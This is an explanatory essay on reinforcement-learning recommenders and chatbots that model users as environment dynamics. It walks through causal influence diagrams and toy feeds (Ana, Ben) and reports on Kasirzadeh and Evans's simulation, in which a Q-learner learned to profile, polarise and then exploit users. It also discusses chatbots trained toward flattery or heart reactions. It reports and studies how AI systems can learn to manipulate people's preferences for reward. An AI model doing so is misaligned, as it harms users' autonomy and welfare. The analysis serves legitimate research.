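# When AI systems model people as environment dynamics rather than as agents

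## People as environment and people as agents

Recommender systems choose which films, posts or products a person sees next, and chatbots choose what to say next. Engineers train some systems of both kinds by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The method divides the world into the learner and its environment, which is everything the learner acts on, and the person using the system is usually treated as part of the environment. Her tastes, beliefs and moods are then among the things the system's actions can change. If changing them raises the score, training favours the actions that do so.

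For some recommenders this is the declared purpose. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, train a system to lead people towards an item that the platform has picked in advance. Their illustration is a science-fiction fan whom the platform wants to interest in comedy. The system offers *WALL-E* (science fiction and animation), then *Zootopia* (animation and comedy), then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty* (comedy). The reward for such a path is

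R = α · IoI + β · IoR + γ · CTR

where IoI is the rise in the log-probability that the user would accept the target item, IoR is the number of places the target climbs in her predicted ranking, and CTR is the average probability that she accepts the items along the way. The Greek letters are weights. A path that leaves her interest in the target where it was earns nothing from IoI or IoR, however much she enjoys the films. All the probabilities come from a program that imitates users, which the researchers fitted to records of past behaviour, so the reward measures movement in a model of the fan and not in any actual fan.

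Most feeds earn reward for clicks or viewing time, so a change in the user increases their reward only if it leads to more of either. Such a change can be welcome. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, refer to "the environment, i.e., the user" and report live tests on a Google platform with billions of users. In one test, they multiplied the reward by four whenever a recommendation led someone to a new topic that they liked. Over six weeks, that group engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap grew with time. Another test also told the system which past items had been pleasant surprises, and more of its casual visitors became frequent ones. Changes in political opinion are more contentious. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found in a randomised experiment that moving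 people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised their engagement and also shifted their political opinions.

### Where the user sits in a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical frame for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the usual definition. Time runs in steps. At each step the learner observes a *state* s and picks an *action* a. One step later it receives a *reward* r, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state s′. The *transition rule*

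p(s′, r | s, a)

gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future.

A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each situation. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H, where the *horizon* H is the number of future steps whose reward the system counts when it chooses an action. Many designs instead use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less. The horizon matters because, if a system counts only the next click, its total reward does not depend on what its user will be like next month.

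The textbook uses "agent" for the learner, which is awkward when the question is whether to treat the *user* as an agent. Calling the learner "the system" and keeping "agent" for people is simpler.

Under the chapter's rule, anything the learner cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This includes even a robot's own motors. It also includes a person reading a feed, because the feed can make her more or less likely to click but cannot determine whether she does. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the system's control, not its knowledge, so she would still be part of the environment even if the system understood her thoroughly. The chapter does allow designers to draw the boundary in different places for different purposes.

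Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define the process for a news feed. The state is a record of recent behaviour, such as clicks by topic over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is an article or a bundle of articles, and the reward comes from clicks or likes. They then show that the state omits users' reasons for clicking, using the example of two students, Alice and Bob. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so the system is in the same state with each of them. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs, so Alice is more likely to read an article on federal politics.

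Something the system cannot see, which Kasirzadeh and Evans write as θ, therefore affects what happens next. θ is an example of a *preference state*, which is whatever in a person determines how they rate things at a given moment, including tastes, beliefs and moods. Kasirzadeh and Evans also draw an arrow from the system's action to the next value of θ, because what people read can change what interests them. They use the term "user tampering" for a policy that exploits this effect to raise long-run reward.

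Chatbots fit the same frame. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, train chatbots against a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person. The chatbot draws its reply y from its policy, given the conversation so far. The simulated user then draws the next message from a distribution u(· | c, H, y), where c is the task and H here is the conversation history. This distribution serves as the transition rule. Phan and colleagues freeze the simulated user's parameters before they train the chatbot, but its messages still depend on what the chatbot has just said, so the chatbot can sway it within a conversation.

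Their simulated user produces private thoughts before it speaks, and they trained it on 13 patterns of behaviour that they found among real users, such as hiding the standard by which they will judge an answer or refusing to clarify a request. A design can therefore model a person's psychology in detail and still put the person in the transition rule. Arguments about "treating users as objects" tend to confuse how richly a system models someone with where the formalism places her.

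A system can also learn to exploit changes in its user that no designer ever wrote down. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a toy model of a video viewer with attention span x, to whom the system shows a video of quality q:

- next attention span = 0.5x + q
- watch time = q · x

If quality stays at 1, the attention span settles at 2 and watch time is 2 per video. If quality stays at 2, the attention span settles at 4 and watch time is 8. Doubling the quality quadruples the watch time because better videos also lengthen the viewer's attention span. Dean and colleagues point out that many common recommenders implicitly treat the viewer's preferences as fixed. The viewer still changes under these recommenders, and a reinforcement learner with a long enough horizon and data that shows the effect of quality on attention can find the actions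 that increase watch time without any equation for the viewer.

### The person as an agent

In all these designs, the user appears only as part of the environment, within the rules that determine how the system's situation changes after each action. The alternative is to represent the user as an agent, someone with goals and beliefs who chooses and responds to reasons.

*MTRec* (2025), a paper from Huawei and three universities, partly models the user as an agent. It notes that earlier reinforcement-learning recommenders treat users as "key components of environment", and it gives the user her own decision process. Her state is her history plus the item on the screen, her actions are to click or to skip, and her reward is her satisfaction. Since nobody can observe that satisfaction, the method infers it by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that she acts to maximise her total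 satisfaction and searches for the reward function that best explains her actions. The recommender trains on this inferred satisfaction in addition to the usual signals. The paper is motivated by cases such as a user who clicks on a catchy headline and feels worse after reading the article. A system that counts clicks scores this as a success, even though her later avoidance of similar stories suggests that she was dissatisfied.

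In a seven-day live test on a short-video platform, average viewing time rose by 7%. A more manipulative feed might also raise viewing time, so the result doesn't show whether users were any happier. The method also uses a simplistic model of the user, treating her as someone who maximises a partly random reward. The randomness allows for shifts in her preferences, but the model doesn't separately represent shifts that the recommender caused.

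A fuller notion of agency needs more than a reward function. A person is *reasons-responsive* if she can recognise considerations for and against something and change her mind or conduct because of them; philosophers have several accounts of what that takes. As a working definition, *manipulation* is influence that changes what someone thinks or does by bypassing this ability. Rival definitions disagree about hard cases, but a feed that shows people posts that provoke anger at midnight, because tired people click on them, is clearly manipulative, unlike a friend who explains why a film is worth two hours.

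Some evidence suggests that people act as agents towards their feeds. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen (2024) built a music player and varied both what participants knew about its algorithm and what they stood to gain from steering it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjust their behaviour on real platforms to shape later recommendations. Some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of them. These are self-reports, so the exact share deserves little weight. But if someone skips a song for this reason, a system that interprets the skip as dislike is wrong about her preferences.

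### Causal influence diagrams

Whether a system stands to gain by changing someone is a question about cause and effect, and there is a graphical way to ask it. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of decisions, other variables and rewards, with arrows showing what affects what. Arrows into a decision show what the system can observe when it decides, and no chain of arrows may loop back on itself. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to work out which variables an optimal system would have a use for controlling. Their example is a feed that earns reward for clicks, and its main arrows are these:

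- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

The concept they introduce is the *instrumental control incentive*. Take a system that follows an optimal policy, and pick a variable X. Now imagine that X behaves as if the system had made some other decision d, while everything else still follows from the decision it really made. If the expected reward comes out different, and does so for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, with U for total reward and X_d for the value X would take under decision d, and given what the system observes,

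E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

"Instrumental" means that control of X is a tool for getting reward.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision. The user's influenced opinions meet this condition, but her original opinions don't, because the posts come too late to affect them. They suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feeling could raise the click rate.

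The theorem shows that if there is no path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. If there is a path, it shows only that *some* numbers consistent with the diagram produce the incentive, and the real ones may not. The test does not measure how strong an incentive is or distinguish a system that would broaden someone's opinions from one that would narrow them. A system can also change a person without an incentive to do so, as a by-product of pursuing something else. A system has an *influence incentive* when changing the person's preference state would raise the reward it is trained on, and establishing this requires numbers as well as a path.

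Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the test to "delicate" parts of the environment, such as political beliefs, which are hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. They split the state into an ordinary part s and a delicate part z. In their simplest diagram, the incentive over z disappears once z no longer affects the reward. This changes only the diagram's arrows, and the person's beliefs are still modeled as part of the environment.

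### A feed with one reader

A small invented case puts these pieces together. Ana opens a feed H times. Her taste is broad at first and may become narrow. At each visit the system either serves mixed items or pushes outrage items, and it earns a reward of 1 if she clicks. Her chances of clicking are:

| Ana's taste | Serve mixed items | Push outrage items |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Narrow | 0.3 | 0.7 |

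One push makes a broad taste narrow from the next visit on. Serving changes nothing, and a narrow taste stays narrow.

Ana's taste is the state, serving and pushing are the actions, and the table and the rule about pushes together form the transition rule. In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the system's choice at the first visit, through Ana's taste at the second, to her click at the second. This path exists only if H is at least 2, because with H = 1 there is no second visit. When the path exists, the diagram admits an incentive to control her taste. Whether the system would gain by narrowing her taste depends on H and the figures in the table.

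The set-up does not record whether Ana would rather keep her broad taste, whether the outrage items gave her any good reason to lose it, or whether she would start skipping them if she noticed their effect on her. A designer could try to add this information by modelling Ana with goals and beliefs that the system takes into account. Another designer might leave the model of Ana unchanged and change the system's reward so that it excludes clicks that come from a taste the system has narrowed. If the feed learns to shift her taste, the fault may lie in its model of the person, in its objective, or in both.

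## The case for putting the user in the environment

Engineers put the user in the environment because a system can then learn from what people do without a theory of why they do it. A bookshop's system, for example, can use records of what customers bought after each recommendation to estimate how recommendations affect later purchases, and choose the next one accordingly. A defender of the practice can say that it is better to take such effects into account because they occur even if the system ignores them, as the video viewer in Dean and colleagues' example illustrates.

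### From a bookshop to language models

*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Heckerman and Brafman, 2005) is an early statement of this view. Most recommenders of the time predicted what a customer would like and recommended it. The paper argues that a shop should instead choose the recommendation that earns the most over the whole sequence of purchases. In its example, an electronics site can suggest a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance of a sale, or a video camera, with a 0.5 chance. The camera may be the better choice because people who buy it are likely to buy accessories later.

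A recommender system built for Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop, treated the customer as part of the environment. The state was the last few books in the customer's basket, the action was a list of recommendations, and the reward was profit. The transition rule gave each book one probability of purchase if the system recommended it and another if it did not, so the system explicitly estimated its own influence on purchases.

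In a live trial, customers who saw these recommendations brought in 28% more profit per session than customers who saw the output of a purely predictive model. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would turn up about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. In a simulation where customers followed the transition rule the system had learned, planning ahead earned 118.5 shekels per session, against 117.0 for recommending the most likely purchases, a much smaller advantage.

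Researchers on spoken dialogue had already taken the same step in the late 1990s. At AT&T, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert treated a conversation about flights as a Markov decision process. The system chose whether to ask another question or look up flights, and it received a penalty for long conversations and poor results. Learning by trial and error took far more conversations than they could hold with real people, so they used a simulated user that answered each question according to fixed probabilities.

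Developers who train chatbots over many turns face the same shortage, and many of them now use language models as simulated users, as Phan and colleagues did. This also means real people don't have to talk to the chatbot early in training, when it is still clumsy. Recommender engineers have begun to use similar programs for testing. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that replaces live trials by simulating a shopper who looks at pages, remembers past actions and gets tired. How well the method works depends on how closely the program's reactions match those of real users. If a simulated user never loses trust in a chatbot that flatters it, training does not penalize the chatbot for flattery.

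### How YouTube's recommender works

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that nominates videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside the video player. Other models also nominate videos, and a separate ranking model determines what viewers see.

The state is a list of numbers that summarises the viewer's history and represents the system's estimate of her current interests. A neural network updates it after each video she watches, based on the video and on context such as her device and the time of day. Videos she ignored leave the state unchanged, because Chen and colleagues assume she didn't notice them and they had no effect on her. The policy uses the state to give each of several million videos a probability of being nominated.

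A video that the user doesn't click gets a reward of zero. If the user clicks, the reward depends on activity such as watch time. The system credits each video with the rewards that follow over the next 4 to 10 hours, and training raises the probability of recommending that video in proportion to the total. If one video leads to an evening of viewing and another leads the user to close the site, the first video's probability rises much more.

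YouTube couldn't let a half-trained policy experiment on its viewers, so the model learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Such logs favour whatever those recommenders favoured, because a mediocre video collects plenty of reward if enough people see it. To correct for this, the engineers multiply each logged example by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose video a in state s, and β is the probability that the older systems did. Suppose that the older systems chose a video 20% of the time in some state and the new policy would choose it 5% of the time. Each logged example then counts for a quarter. Videos that the new policy favours more than the old systems did count for more than one, up to a cap of about 20, since a few examples with enormous weights would make training erratic. A further multiplier shrinks as a video becomes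 near-certain to appear, which leaves room on the page for other videos.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that this correction adjusts for which video the older systems chose in a given state, but not for how often the new policy would bring viewers into that state. If the new policy gradually changed its viewers, its training would still reflect the mix of viewers the older systems had produced, until enough of its own logs came in.

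The gains in live tests were small. Adding data from partly randomised recommendations raised watch time by 0.07%. Reweighting the logs produced no significant change in watch time, although people viewed 0.53% more videos. The multiplier for pages with several videos raised watch time by 0.85%. These gains add up to a great deal of viewing on a site as large as YouTube, but they don't show that looking ahead helps, because the old and new models in each test used the same reward over the same number of hours. The gains came from better use of the data. Rawat likewise observes that none of the experiments isolates the effect of treating recommendation as a sequence.

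Facebook's engineers built a check for this into Horizon, a platform they have used to decide whether to send someone a notification. As Rawat describes it, the platform fits a model to past data and looks for a feature of the state that both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward. If it finds none, the engineers can use a simpler method that ignores the future. When the feature describes the user, finding one almost meets Everitt and colleagues' condition for an incentive to control her, which is a path from the decision through the feature to the reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore most useful in the same cases where a system might increase its reward by changing people.

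### Training on retention

Several platforms disclosed in 2025 and 2026 that they train on *retention*, meaning whether people come back over the following days or weeks, though few train on it directly. *SaFRO* (2026), which describes a search system for short videos, calls retention data coarse, noisy and delayed. The system is rewarded for signs that a user will return, but the reward is zero if the user had to rephrase the search.

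In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of retention at Pinterest. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% of whom went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two. The researchers screened roughly a thousand measures of behaviour for ones that predicted this change. Saving images and following long chains of related images, which they call a "rabbit hole", both predicted it. People who browsed lightly across many topics were less likely to make this change, after adjusting for how much each person had seen. Pinterest has since built rewards based on these findings into its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

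An earlier Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trained a ranking model on whether people returned to images they had saved. In a two-month trial with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose 0.95% to 1.42%.

Meta applied similar reasoning to its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI to earn heart reactions, which people give to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on the first day were more likely to be active in the second week. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, although it had scored lower on helpfulness and safety in earlier tests.

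Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports better retention after the company added survey answers to its ranking system for Facebook's short videos. People rate on a five-point scale how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

Spotify's researchers are unusually direct about wanting to change behaviour. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) modelled outcomes over weeks or months in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) explains the hypothesis behind that work, that recommendations serve listeners in the long run by helping them form habits around particular items. One model predicts whether someone will briefly try an item, and a "stickiness" model predicts how strong the resulting habit will be.

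The Pinterest and Meta AI designs account for long-term effects through the reward rather than through a long planning horizon. Pinterest's ranking models can favour images that turn occasional visitors into regular ones without planning a sequence of recommendations. A short horizon in the code is therefore weak evidence that training ignores long-run effects on users. A system can also use reinforcement learning without planning for those effects. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed recommenders, use it only to match the scores of an existing ranking model. Their own system extends YouTube's method to whole music-listening sessions, but they tested it on stored data and a simulated listener.

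### The clickbait argument

Clickbait is engineers' best argument that long horizons protect users. A misleading headline gets the next click but reduces the reader's trust in the feed somewhat, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

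Suppose that Ben visits a feed every day, and that a single piece of clickbait destroys his trust in it for good. His chances of clicking are:

| Ben's attitude | Solid item | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the feed | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Distrusts the feed | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a horizon of one visit, the system serves clickbait, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. With a horizon of two, serving clickbait first yields 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 expected clicks, while serving a solid item first and clickbait second yields 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the best plan starts with the solid item. If the system draws up a new two-visit plan each day, it always puts the clickbait off until tomorrow and Ben never sees any. Over ten visits, serving only solid items earns 5 expected clicks, and starting with clickbait earns 0.8 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.5. If the system has no fixed horizon and discounts future rewards, solid items earn more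 than starting with clickbait whenever the discount factor is above 0.6.

The argument is sound for cases like Ben's, but the protection has limits. It relies on future visits, so a system that predicted Ben was about to leave for good would lose no future clicks by serving him clickbait before he left. The horizon must also be long enough for the damage to show. YouTube's window of 4 to 10 hours would miss a loss of trust that kept viewers away the following week. Finally, looking ahead helps Ben only because distrust makes him click less. The harmful change in Ana's feed makes her click more, so a longer horizon works against her.

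### Teaching and therapy

Some systems are meant to change the people who use them. Carroll and colleagues give educational assistants and therapy chatbots as examples where influence may be the product's main purpose. A mathematics tutor that earns reward for correct answers and treats the student's skill as fixed would keep setting exercises she can already do. Training favours a harder lesson only if the transition rule includes how today's lesson affects what she can do next week, and the horizon is long enough to count the benefit.

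Holding a person's preferences fixed can also do harm. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start and then trains to maximise that approval. If Charlie first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

These examples make a good case for modelling how people change, but they don't settle what the system should be rewarded for. Two tutors could have the same accurate model of a student and teach her very differently if one were rewarded for her exam results and the other for hours spent in the app. A mathematics tutor can also be judged by whether the student can solve the equation, which doesn't depend on her tastes. Most feeds lack such a standard, because they are scored on the reactions of the person they are changing.

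### What the position assumes

The engineers' case depends on reward continuing to track a person's good as she changes. If θ₀ is her preference state at the first visit and θ₁ her state at the second, a typical recommender maximises

r(θ₀) + r(θ₁) + r(θ₂) + …

so each visit's score comes from the person as she is by then. Carroll and colleagues call this "real-time reward". When clickbait makes Ben distrustful, his later clicks fall and the score reflects the harm. If clickbait gave him a taste for more of it, his clicks would rise and the same score would register an improvement.

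Engineers often assume that reward tracks welfare, even before users change. *xMTF* (2025), which describes a deployed video recommender, uses daily watch time as a long-term reward "reflecting overall user satisfaction". When people viewed 0.53% more videos in one of the YouTube tests, Chen and colleagues took it as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more. They also treated the test that raised watch time by 0.85% as an improvement, even though the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

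Higher retention is also not always better for users. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a live trial on Wantedly, a job-matching platform, that compared two kinds of recommendations, one meant to retain users and the other meant to produce as many matches as possible. The trial counted a user as lost if she was never active during the test period, so someone who stopped visiting because she had found a job would count as lost.

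Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people's interests evolve and that a fixed substitute for long-term value can become outdated. They expect rewards based on current behaviour to keep up with these changes. Such rewards help the system follow people's interests but don't distinguish a change people would welcome from one they would regret. Meta's survey comes closer to asking people what they value, but people answer according to their interests at the time, including any that the feed gave them, so a viewer whose interests the feed had narrowed could honestly give every video five out of five.

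## User tampering: gaining reward by changing the user

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like. The algorithm can reliably find something that a predictable person will click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm could get more clicks by making its users more extreme. He repeats the argument in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and suggests that the effect may be contributing to polarisation in many countries.

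The step from predictability to clicks is a little quick, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the system no reward. The reward depends on how often a person clicks on the best item the system could show them. For example, if one reader clicks on half of all left-wing articles and half of all right-wing ones, while another clicks on 90% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, their average is the same. But a system that knows their tastes gets 0.9 clicks per article from the second reader and only 0.5 from the first. Extreme views therefore help the system only if the people who hold them are especially likely to click on some kind of item. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) presents a mathematical model in which this is true and a recommender collects more clicks from people with extreme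 opinions, but that is a property of the model.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Russell's argument in principle but questions whether it describes today's systems. According to the post, changing people is hard, so random variation in their behaviour and the larger gain from serving their present tastes would swamp any gain from changing them. The post distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos very predictably without any change in her underlying preferences.

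### When it pays to narrow Ana's taste

Over H visits to Ana's feed, a system that always serves mixed items gets an average of 0.5H clicks. One that always pushes outrage items gets an average of 0.2 + 0.7(H − 1), because the first push permanently narrows her taste and raises her chance of clicking on later outrage items from 0.2 to 0.7.

| Visits (H) | Always serve | Always push |
|---|---|---|
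| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

No other plan beats both of these. Once Ana's taste is narrow, pushing is always better, and delaying the first push loses 0.2 clicks per visit. The best policy is therefore to serve at every visit if H is 1 or 2, and to push from the first visit if H is 3 or more.

The first push loses the system 0.3 clicks, and each later visit gains it 0.2. If Ana's narrow taste led her to click on outrage items only half the time, the system would never recover the loss, however far ahead it planned.

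If the system has no fixed horizon and discounts future rewards, pushing yields more reward whenever the discount factor is above 0.6. Above the same threshold, a system stops serving clickbait to Ben, the reader who loses trust in a feed that misleads him. Engineers who raised the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 to protect Ben would therefore make it more rewarding for the same system to narrow Ana's taste. Carroll and colleagues describe a general version of this trade-off, in which lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it optimal for the system to form addictive habits in users, and shortening it to prevent addiction may bring the clickbait back.

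The example also illustrates how much noise matters. With three visits, the two plans differ by only 0.1 clicks per reader, and an engineer would have to try each plan on about 530 readers for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. With ten visits, about eight readers per plan would be enough. Real effects are probably much smaller than Ana's, and detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many readers. Large platforms have that many, so noise makes the strategy harder to find but doesn't alone rule out Russell's argument.

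### What counts as tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans turn Russell's worry into something one can look for in a causal influence diagram. They start with a diagram that contains only what the system records. In this diagram, every path from a recommendation to reward runs through recorded clicks, and nothing looks wrong, because designers want the system to bring about states in which people have liked its recommendations. But Alice and Bob, the students whose identical clicks hid different interests, show that such a diagram leaves out a cause of later clicks. Adding that cause, the hidden preference variable θ, reveals another path:

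recommendation → θ at the next step → response to the next recommendation → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans don't specify how recommendations change θ, and they allow θ to depend on any of its earlier values. Longer paths pass through many successive values of θ, so the analysis also covers slow changes.

They then give two definitions. User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some step, meaning that it can affect θ and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy π makes a different recommendation from π′, the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

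Ana's feed shows why they need both. With two visits, a narrow taste at the second visit would be worth 0.7 clicks and a broad one only 0.5, so tampering is arguably learnable. The system doesn't exploit it, because the push needed to narrow her taste loses more clicks than it gains. With three visits, the system does exploit tampering, because it pushes at once, whereas it would always serve if pushes didn't change her taste.

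Exploitation in this sense need not be bad for the user. A far-sighted system withholds clickbait from Ben because clickbait would destroy his trust. If nothing could affect his trust, the same training would produce a system that served him clickbait every day. Because the two policies differ, withholding clickbait counts as exploiting user tampering, at least if θ includes trust. Kasirzadeh and Evans do intend θ to cover beliefs and opinions as well as tastes. Their definition identifies policies that depend on influence over the user, but a further standard is needed to determine which of those policies are harmful.

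### Why it is not reward tampering

A recommender system's reward depends on how the user reacts, so the user might seem to be part of its reward function. Changing her would then be a case of *reward tampering*, a problem researchers had already studied. In reward tampering, a system alters the parameters of its own reward function so that outcomes score higher than its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded according to its estimate of what its owner wants might shift that estimate towards "dirty floors are fine".

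Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that recommenders are different because polarising a user leaves the reward function unchanged. If the function gives one point per click, a polarised user's click still adds one point, like anyone else's. Polarisation changes the chance that a recommendation leads to a click, which is part of the transition rule, so they describe user tampering as "transition tampering". Protecting the reward code from interference therefore does nothing to prevent it.

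The distinction also affects which remedies are available. Work on reward tampering usually assumes that the reward parameters have a correct value, which the system tries to estimate and cannot alter. But recommendations alter people's tastes, and most recommenders never estimate those tastes explicitly. Three of the proposed remedies also depend on a condition called *uninformativity*, under which the hidden parameters have no effect on the next state the system observes. A recommender cannot meet this condition because its state records clicks, which depend on taste. Engineers could delete the record of clicks, but the system would then have no way to learn which recommendations work.

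A fourth remedy could carry over in principle. It rewards the system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's tastes, instead of for actual engagement. But if that model never changes, a user who becomes interested in politics on her own will still see very little of it. If the model learns from her behaviour, the system can influence the model again.

The line between the reward and the transitions depends partly on notation. One could describe the same feed's expected reward as the probability of a click given θ, which would make θ look like a parameter of the reward. Carroll and colleagues' "real-time reward" takes roughly this form. The three remedies would still fail under this notation, because recommendations would still change θ and clicks would still reveal it.

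### The simulation

To find out whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small news feed. At each of 30 steps, the system recommends an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and it earns 1 if the user clicks. Five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
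| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the model multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor p, which averages more than 1. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. The chance of clicking cannot exceed 0.75, and nothing the system does changes the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on field research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

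The system sees only six numbers, which are how many articles from each source it has recommended and how many of those the user has clicked on. It learns by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the entry:

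Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate available in the new state. The step size α sets how much of the gap to close. Over many episodes, these updates carry information about late rewards back to early decisions, so a right-wing article that earns nothing now can gain a high value from the clicks on left-wing articles that follow it.

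Industrial systems replace the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because the tabular method provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless policy only because it had failed to find a better one. The convergence proof assumes that the state captures everything relevant to the future, but here the users' changing click probabilities are hidden, so the proof gives reason to expect a good policy without showing that the learned one was optimal.

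After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the policy had three phases:

- **Profiling.** For roughly the first quarter of the episode, the system mostly tried centrist and left-wing articles to find out whom it was dealing with.
- **Polarising.** In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on.
- **Satisfying.** In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often.

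With right-wing users it did the reverse, and with the centrist it followed her initial tastes. Retraining produced much the same policy each time. The three phases also appeared with four new users whose starting click probabilities had not appeared in training, such as an "extremely left" user who clicked on left-wing articles half the time and on anything else 5% of the time.

### How much the simulation establishes

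Nobody instructed the system to polarise users, and it had no direct access to θ. It learned the strategy from counts of recommendations and clicks, which is good evidence that ordinary training can produce user tampering when tampering increases reward.

In this environment, however, the designers' own rule made it pay. Take the strong-left user and suppose that the system already knows who she is. Showing her a right-wing article at the first step costs 0.3 clicks, since she would have clicked on a left-wing one with probability 0.4 and clicks on this one with probability 0.1. In return, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises from 0.4 to 0.4p for the other 29 steps. The article is worth showing if

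29 × 0.4 × (p − 1) > 0.3

which holds once p averages more than about 1.026. A lasting rise of under 3% per article is enough. The rule also contains no force in the other direction, as users never drift back to their old tastes or leave because they dislike what they see. The new users obeyed the same rule, so they tested whether the policy could cope with different starting tastes and not whether it would work on people who react differently.

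The comparison with a simpler policy is harder to interpret, because the simpler policy polarised people too. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far, and it earned similar total reward. They find this worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though policies that did not exploit tampering could do about as well. The result could also be reassuring, since a platform that ruled out deliberate polarisation might lose very little. However, about three of the baseline's ten random articles would come from the side a partisan user opposed, while the learned policy devoted seven or eight steps mainly to such articles. A fairer comparison would train the same algorithm with the polarising rule switched off, to get the policy π′ in their definition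 of exploitation, and then run that policy on users who do polarise.

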